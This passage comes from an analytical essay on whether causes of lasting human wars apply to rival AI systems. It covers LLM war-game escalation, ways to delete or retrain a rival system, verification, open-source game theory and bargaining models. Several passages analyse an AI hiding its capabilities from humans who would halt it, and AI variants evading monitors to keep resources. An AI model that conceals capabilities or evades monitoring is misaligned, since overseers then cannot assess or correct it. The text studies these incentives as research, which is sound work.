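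The scenarios pushed in the same direction. One included a warning that allies would defect if the models backed down, and another included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Payne answers the concern about prompting by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in identical scenarios. This is a good reason to think the prompts did not determine how far each model escalated. But all three models refused to concede, and the most obvious explanation is the rules and warnings they shared.

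A player could also eliminate its opponent, because a large enough lead in territory ended the game with a knockout. Payne says in one place that 86 percent of games ended this way, and in another that 19 of the 21 did. The players were therefore mostly trying to eliminate their opponents and had little reason to coexist with them.

The models' memory may have made matters worse. They could see their opponent's last five turns, but a major nuclear betrayal stayed in the record longer because Payne wanted to imitate how people remember intense events. Liu and colleagues' results, which come from different models, suggest that a record filled with betrayals can itself reduce cooperation.

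Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games, which could last 40 turns, the highest level it reached was typically moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. It won none of its open-ended games against other models but 75 percent of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But knowing when the game would end also led to more attacks in Chupilkin's game, and both Gemini models in the table above stopped cooperating in the last round. Rivals that cannot eliminate each other seldom have a date after which retaliation stops, so games with a deadline probably make lasting rivalries look more dangerous than they are.

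In the game most like a bounded conflict, GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline. For 40 turns, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one slowly lost territory. This was a single game, and it ended only because the turns ran out.

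## Which features would carry over to rival AI systems

How far the evidence about people applies to two rival AI systems depends on whom the systems act for. A state that uses an AI system to break into an enemy's networks or advise its own commanders adds a weapon to an existing rivalry. Both states still have territory, citizens and missiles, so most findings about rival states should still hold. A state's enemies may fear an AI system even if the state doesn't control it. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American power, although DeepMind is a private company.

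Systems that act for rival firms compete under laws that courts enforce, and a firm that keeps losing goes bankrupt. Such systems may even collude. Hammond and colleagues cite as evidence research on German gasoline stations, which found that margins rose by 28 percent in markets with only two sellers after the stations adopted pricing software.

A system could also pursue goals of its own, with no state or firm behind it. This case is the most speculative, and human evidence helps least here. The system wouldn't need to have feelings. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, which is all that bargaining theory needs.

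### What elimination means for software

A rival AI system might survive any single attack because copies of it exist elsewhere. Eliminating it could mean deleting every copy, cutting off the computing power the copies need, or retraining the system to pursue other goals.

Deleting an AI system is the closest equivalent to destroying an army. But if the system acts for a state, the state is the actual rival, and it can train or buy another system, much as it could replace a sunken warship. If the system pursues its own goals, deleting every copy would end the rivalry, but the attacker would have to know that no copy remained.

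Cutting off an AI system's computing power stops it from acting but leaves it intact. The system could resume the conflict if it regained computing power, so the cutoff would have to be permanent to eliminate it. Chips and power stations are the part of an AI system that most resembles territory, because they are physical, expensive and slow to replace.

Retraining a rival system is more like a change of government than a military defeat. The same software runs on the same machines, but it no longer pursues what the two sides were fighting over. The attacker also gains more than it would by deleting the system, because it ends up with one that works. But the change may not last. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests.

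Two AI systems could be unable to eliminate each other in one way but able to in another. If neither could delete the other's copies but each could cut off the other's electricity, each would have a reason to strike first. This would be less stable than a rivalry in which both are safe from every kind of attack.

### Private information

Long-standing human enemies usually know each other well, which is why Fearon doubts that ignorance explains long wars. AI systems could learn about each other even faster, because one that obtained a copy of its rival could run it thousands of times and record how it responds to threats and offers.

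Rivals would still have reasons to hide information. Hammond and colleagues argue that the resulting bargaining failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not prevent them.

Mohseni derives a reason for a system to hide its strength. Suppose humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, but such systems are rare enough that humans let a system continue if it appears weak. If continuing is worth 100 to a capable system and tests detect concealment 70 percent of the time, the system gains by hiding whenever it loses less than 30 in doing so. This holds whether or not the system's goals are harmful, so concealment is not evidence of bad intentions. A system would have the same incentive if a rival planned to attack it before it grew too strong.

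More information doesn't always help the side an AI system is meant to serve. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games, adding an informed AI leaves a defender worse off because the AI cannot credibly promise to stay silent.

Private information seems likely to carry over, and it could last longer than it does between human enemies because years of experience with one version of a system may reveal little about its replacement. It should do less harm between firms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites theoretical results in which costly delay often leads to rapid agreement, though some loss remains because each side still has private information.

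### Promises between systems

Fearon's and Powell's accounts of commitment problems do not require the parties to be human. A side, human or AI, that expects to be much stronger next year cannot credibly promise to keep this year's terms. If AI capabilities grow quickly and unevenly, power could shift faster between AI systems than it does between armies.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a promise made now may not bind a state that later becomes far more powerful, and that the state's aims may change in the meantime. Both difficulties apply directly to AI systems, and developers can change a system's aims by retraining or replacing it.

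Making a large sacrifice would not prove a state's good intentions. Suppose a restrained state would gain 20 by avoiding a preventive attack, while an aggressive one would gain 20 plus another 50 from dominating its rival later. The aggressive state would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would make to look harmless.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that a state loses only if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from attacking, which AI could make enormous. A sufficiently powerful state might also take its chips back by force.

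Evidence from civil wars suggests that enforcement matters a lot. Walter's *Committing to Peace* found that after signing a treaty, combatants almost always returned to war unless a third party enforced or verified the transition. With such help, negotiations almost always succeeded. Third parties may have chosen the easier cases, but the contrast is large.

Rival firms have the courts as a third-party enforcer, and some rival states share an ally that can fill that role. Two AI systems more capable than any possible enforcer would have no such third party. Mohseni suggests setting up enforcement early, before a system can outthink the enforcer.

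### Reading the other side's code

Software might solve the commitment problem in a way that governments can't, because one program can read another. Game theorists study this with open-source games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation earns each program 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, but without access to the code, each player does better by defecting.

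One solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but changing a single character ends the cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a more flexible program called DupocBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

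Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem of logic, which says that if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because if a proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses this theorem.

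Neither player gains by submitting a different program. A program that defects against DupocBot gets at most 1 point, because DupocBot finds no proof that it will cooperate and defects too. If DupocBot can prove that a program will cooperate, both programs cooperate and the player still gets 3 points.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial transparency, where each program receives only some information about which program it faces. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation. Even imperfect inspection might therefore help rivals cooperate.

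In practice, reading code has been much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which analyzing opponents' programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored them. Language models have since improved the prospects for such analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

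Accuracy of 88 percent would be enough for small agreements but not for large ones. Suppose half of all programs are trustworthy and the inspector makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Then 12 percent of the programs that pass inspection would be untrustworthy. Relying on one that passed would not be worthwhile if the loss from betrayal were more than about seven times the gain from the agreement. Newer models should be better at inspection, but rivals would also have more reason to write misleading code than whoever wrote these strategies did.

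The strategies were also short, readable scripts, whereas Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe a neural network's weights as opaque. Two AI systems could each hand one decision, such as whether to launch an attack, to a short program that both can read. Each would then need evidence that the other's program controlled the decision and that the other system could not act without it. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications.

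### Why verification is hard

Rivals could also try to verify what a system does instead of how it works. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary would have to be confident that the powerful systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to attack it, and that no others exist. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power inside a rival's territory.

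A successful inspection could quickly become outdated. The owner might retrain the system the next day or use it to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its limits on to the next one, but they think this would be technically very difficult. The requirement could also lock in mistakes in a system's goals, which developers need to be able to correct.

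*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how states could locate computing hardware, check that known hardware is not running a large training run, and confirm that a model evaluation is genuine. It assumes substantial political will, which enemies often lack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that checking publicly available AI products would miss secret uses, such as cyberattacks.

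Inspection is risky because an inspector who can see how a system works might learn how to build a better one or find a way to break it. Friendly firms might accept that risk, but enemies would be giving each other information useful in a fight.

The ability to make reliable commitments would not necessarily make rival AI systems peaceful, because it also makes their threats more credible. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were killed. If two AI systems each irrevocably commit to demanding 60 percent of the same resource, conflict is certain because neither can back down.

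The commitment problem carries over more clearly than any other cause of long human conflicts. Courts can contain it between firms, but between states, AI could make it worse by shifting power faster. AI systems with their own goals might have a way around it that humans lack, but only if someone first solves the verification problem.

### One system for both sides

Rivals could build a single system to act for both, so that neither has to trust the other's promises. Hostile states, for example, might use one to administer a disputed waterway. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that such a system would not treat the two sides equally over time if they had different expectations.

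In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen yet. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

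Critch and Russell proved that a shared system that never misses a chance to benefit both sides gives more weight over time to the side that predicted events better. The other side can end up with nothing. Both rivals could sincerely welcome such a system at first, but the one that turned out to be wrong would later want to leave. The system would therefore still need some way to hold that side to the agreement.

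### Would more capable systems settle?

Very capable systems might find a settlement because fighting wastes resources. They could consider many more possible deals than human diplomats can, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI could also monitor agreements or mediate. Two systems built from the same model might have a further reason to cooperate. Each could expect the other to reason as it does, so its own decision to attack would be evidence that the other will attack too.

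Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that cooperation is a separate skill from intelligence. Capable parties can still hold false beliefs about each other, make incompatible commitments or disagree about what is fair.

Two standard rules from bargaining theory show how a disagreement about fairness could prevent a deal. Suppose two systems, A and B, are dividing 100 hours of computing time, but B can use at most 50. If they fail to agree, neither gets any. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two gains, which is 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the gains proportional to the most each side could gain, so A gets 67 hours and B gets 33. If each insists on the rule that favors it, they demand 117 hours between them, even though neither has miscalculated or hidden anything.

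Experiments don't show that greater capability alone makes AI systems cooperate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models with stronger reasoning defected more readily in one-round games. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between language models, only 1 of 14 peace proposals succeeded. But the models could hope to win, and a win was worth three times as much as a draw, so they had a reason to refuse peace that rivals unable to eliminate each other would lack.

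The experiments count against the idea that smarter systems will automatically settle, but they don't support the claim that capability causes conflict. Capable systems should find settlements more easily when the obstacle is a complex deal. They may do no better than people when one side would gain by breaking the deal.

### Income, regrowth and patrons

Some rebels sell drugs or minerals to pay for a war. An AI system could similarly keep earning money from customers during a conflict, which might take up only a small part of its computing power. But chips used for fighting can't serve customers, and customers may avoid a provider that is under attack. Income during conflict probably carries over if fighting takes up little of a system's resources, but not if it takes up most of them.

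Rival AI systems would also be able to rebuild after attacks, but their hardware would be harder to replace than their skills. Hezbollah had the opposite problem, since it could replace drones within months but not experienced commanders. A skilled AI system is easy to copy, while the chips and electricity to run the copies may take much longer to obtain. An attacker would therefore set its rival back further by destroying data centers than by deleting programs, which could draw states into a physical war over a contest between their systems.

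Patrons would matter as long as AI systems relied on someone else's hardware. A state's system already has a patron, while one with its own goals would need a supplier of chips and power. In Mohseni's model, however, a supplier gains influence only if the system cannot get the same thing elsewhere, so when several suppliers compete, none can demand much.

*civil war termination* (2013) examines 30 randomly chosen cases and finds fairly strong support for the idea that changes in foreign intervention commonly end civil wars by shifting the military balance. Losing a supplier could be just as decisive for an AI system, but the rivalry would then end in defeat rather than settlement.

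### Lines, publics and exhaustion

Land would matter less to software than computing power, energy and data. Computing power is easier to divide than Kashmir, since two systems could use the same chips on alternate days. Computing power also has no religious or national meaning unless people give it one. Territory should therefore mostly stop being a cause of conflict for systems with their own goals, though not for the states that own such systems.

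The loss of visible lines, such as borders, would matter more. Governments know when troops cross a border, but a network intrusion can go unnoticed for months, and the victim may not know who is responsible. Rivals could instead agree not to attack certain targets, as India and Pakistan did with nuclear installations. Such limits would work only if both sides could detect violations, so they would need verification that a border does not.

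Domestic politics carries over unchanged wherever people decide what the systems do. A system with its own goals has no voters to punish it for making concessions, but its variants might compete. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources grow faster than those that share with humans. The same reasoning could apply to sharing with a rival. Suppose a conciliatory variant gives up 20 percent of its resources, a selfish one gives up nothing, and monitors catch selfish variants half the time. The selfish ones will spread unless each one caught loses at least 40 percent of its resources.

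Inherited hostility is less certain to carry over. The beliefs Bar-Tal describes help people endure loss, which software has no obvious need to do. But language models learn from human writing and may pick up tendencies such as vengefulness, which Hammond and colleagues suggest reducing by changing the training data. Liu and colleagues found that a long record of betrayals can also make models less cooperative. Hostility could therefore persist without emotion, but developers could edit a system's memory or retrain it much more easily than a government could change a nation's beliefs.

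War-weariness mostly should not carry over to AI systems, because it comes from people becoming exhausted and families refusing to accept more deaths. A system would stop fighting only if the expected losses exceeded the expected gains, and those losses might stay the same for years. The painful stalemate that Zartman describes could still lead to negotiations if the conflict consumed resources that both systems needed. Rival states that handed the fighting to machines might spare their publics much of the suffering that would otherwise push leaders toward peace.

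### Time to pause

Human rivals have often used the hours or days between moves to avoid war. In 1996, for example, American officials telephoned Greek and Turkish leaders while the two countries' ships gathered around an islet. Automated systems could exchange many attacks before anyone made such a call.

In one example of the danger, American stocks lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes on May 6, 2010. According to studies cited by Hammond and colleagues, high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading interrupted the fall, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses in interactions between AI systems in critical areas.

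A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but two enemies have no authority that can make both pause. Each might fear that the other would use a pause to prepare an attack. Even when people have time to intervene, they don't always use it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American missile defense system identified a British plane as a target, and its operators had one minute to override it. They trusted the system, which shot the plane down and killed both people on board.

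Time to pause would therefore not carry over by default. It would have to be part of an agreement or built into the systems, and each side would need to believe the other could not bypass it.

### Fearon's model with different numbers

Fearon's model can show how some of these differences affect the chances of peace. Here, the government in the model represents the AI system that is ahead, and the rebels represent the one that is behind. Neither can ever eliminate the other. The leading system controls a resource worth 1 per period and can take back any share it has given up, except when it is temporarily weak.

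The starting case is the earlier example in which the leader is weak in one period out of ten. Peace can hold only if the leader's later gains from breaking a deal plus the value of fighting to the rival total no more than 10, the value of the whole resource.

| Case | Leader's later gains from breaking a deal | Rival's value of fighting | Sum | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 | Yes |
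| Cheaper fighting: each side receives 0.15 more per period | 6.2 | 4.5 | 10.7 | No |
| Rarely reversed lead: the leader is weak in 1 period out of 100 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 11.4 | No |
| Cheaper fighting, with a certain penalty of 1 for breaking a deal | 5.2 | 4.5 | 9.7 | Yes |

Peace is harder to reach when each side loses less by fighting, because both sides then need a better offer to stop. With these numbers, peace becomes impossible once each side's losses fall by about a tenth of what the resource yields per period. Software attacks that risk no soldiers could have this effect, unless they provoke a response that causes much greater losses.

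A lead that is rarely reversed also rules out a lasting deal, but it makes war less frequent. The rival can attack only when the leader is weak, so it waits an average of 100 periods for a chance instead of 10, and it gets nothing until then. An observer might mistake this long peace for a settlement.

An enforceable deal has the opposite effect. When fighting does little harm to either side, peace would become possible if every violation brought a penalty of just over 0.7, where 1 is the value of everything the two are fighting over in one period. If inspectors detected only one violation in four, the penalty would have to be about 3. Better verification therefore reduces the penalty needed to make the deal hold.

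Both systems survive in every row of the table, but peace is possible in only two rows. If each side instead lost more by fighting than it gained, at least one would do better to stop, because neither could ever win. Survival therefore rules out one way for the conflict to end, but it doesn't determine whether two rivals fight. Whether they could live in peace depends on how much each side loses by fighting, how stable the lead is and what means of enforcement exist.

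The numbers are invented, and in the model only the leader can break a deal. Two AI systems might each be able to break one, which would make peace harder than the table implies. Where the table shows that peace can hold, the systems might still fight because each expects the other to.

### When one system is much stronger

A system that cannot be eliminated may still have very little power. Mohseni studies what happens to a weaker party as a stronger one grows more capable. The paper is about humans and AI, but its reasoning could also apply to two unequal AI systems.

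In the model, a stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one has two reasons to leave it a good share of resources. It may depend on what the weaker party supplies, and the weaker party may be able to damage it. The weaker party can do at least as well as it did alone only if

*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here *x* is the share of resources it needs for that, 1 − θ is the fraction of the stronger party's output that depends on cooperation, and γ is the fraction the weaker party could destroy if they failed to agree.

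Suppose the weaker party needs 30 percent of the resources. The stronger party relies on the weaker one for 20 percent of its output and could lose another 15 percent in a conflict. Its total potential loss is 35 percent, which is more than the weaker party needs, so a good agreement is possible. If the stronger party's output then doubles while the damage its opponent can do stays the same, that damage falls to 7.5 percent of output. The total falls to 27.5 percent, and no acceptable agreement leaves the weaker party as well off as before.

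Most of Mohseni's results assume that the stronger party loses nothing in a conflict (γ = 0), which is a poor description of rivals that can hurt each other. The assumption matters even more for two AI systems that have never traded, because neither depends on the other and the weaker one can bargain only with the losses it could inflict (γ).

Mohseni also assumes that γ shrinks as the stronger party becomes more capable. This is plausible if its defenses improve and its opponent can destroy only a fixed amount. But a larger system may have more data centers to attack. If the weaker system could always disable a tenth of what the stronger one had built, its bargaining position would not worsen as the stronger one grew.

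The model explains the terms of an agreement better than it explains whether the parties will fight, because it assumes that they reach an agreement whenever one would benefit both. In a two-period version, however, humans can halt AI development, and they may do so even though a later agreement could benefit both sides, because the AI cannot commit to it. A weaker AI system that could still stop its rival's growth would have the same reason to act early.

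A stronger system might also ignore a weaker one. Mohseni accepts that if an AI can achieve its goals without taking anything humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails. The argument that humans end up worse off requires the AI to compete with them for land, energy or materials. Two AI systems would probably compete for the same chips and electricity, unless their goals were modest enough for both to have all they needed.
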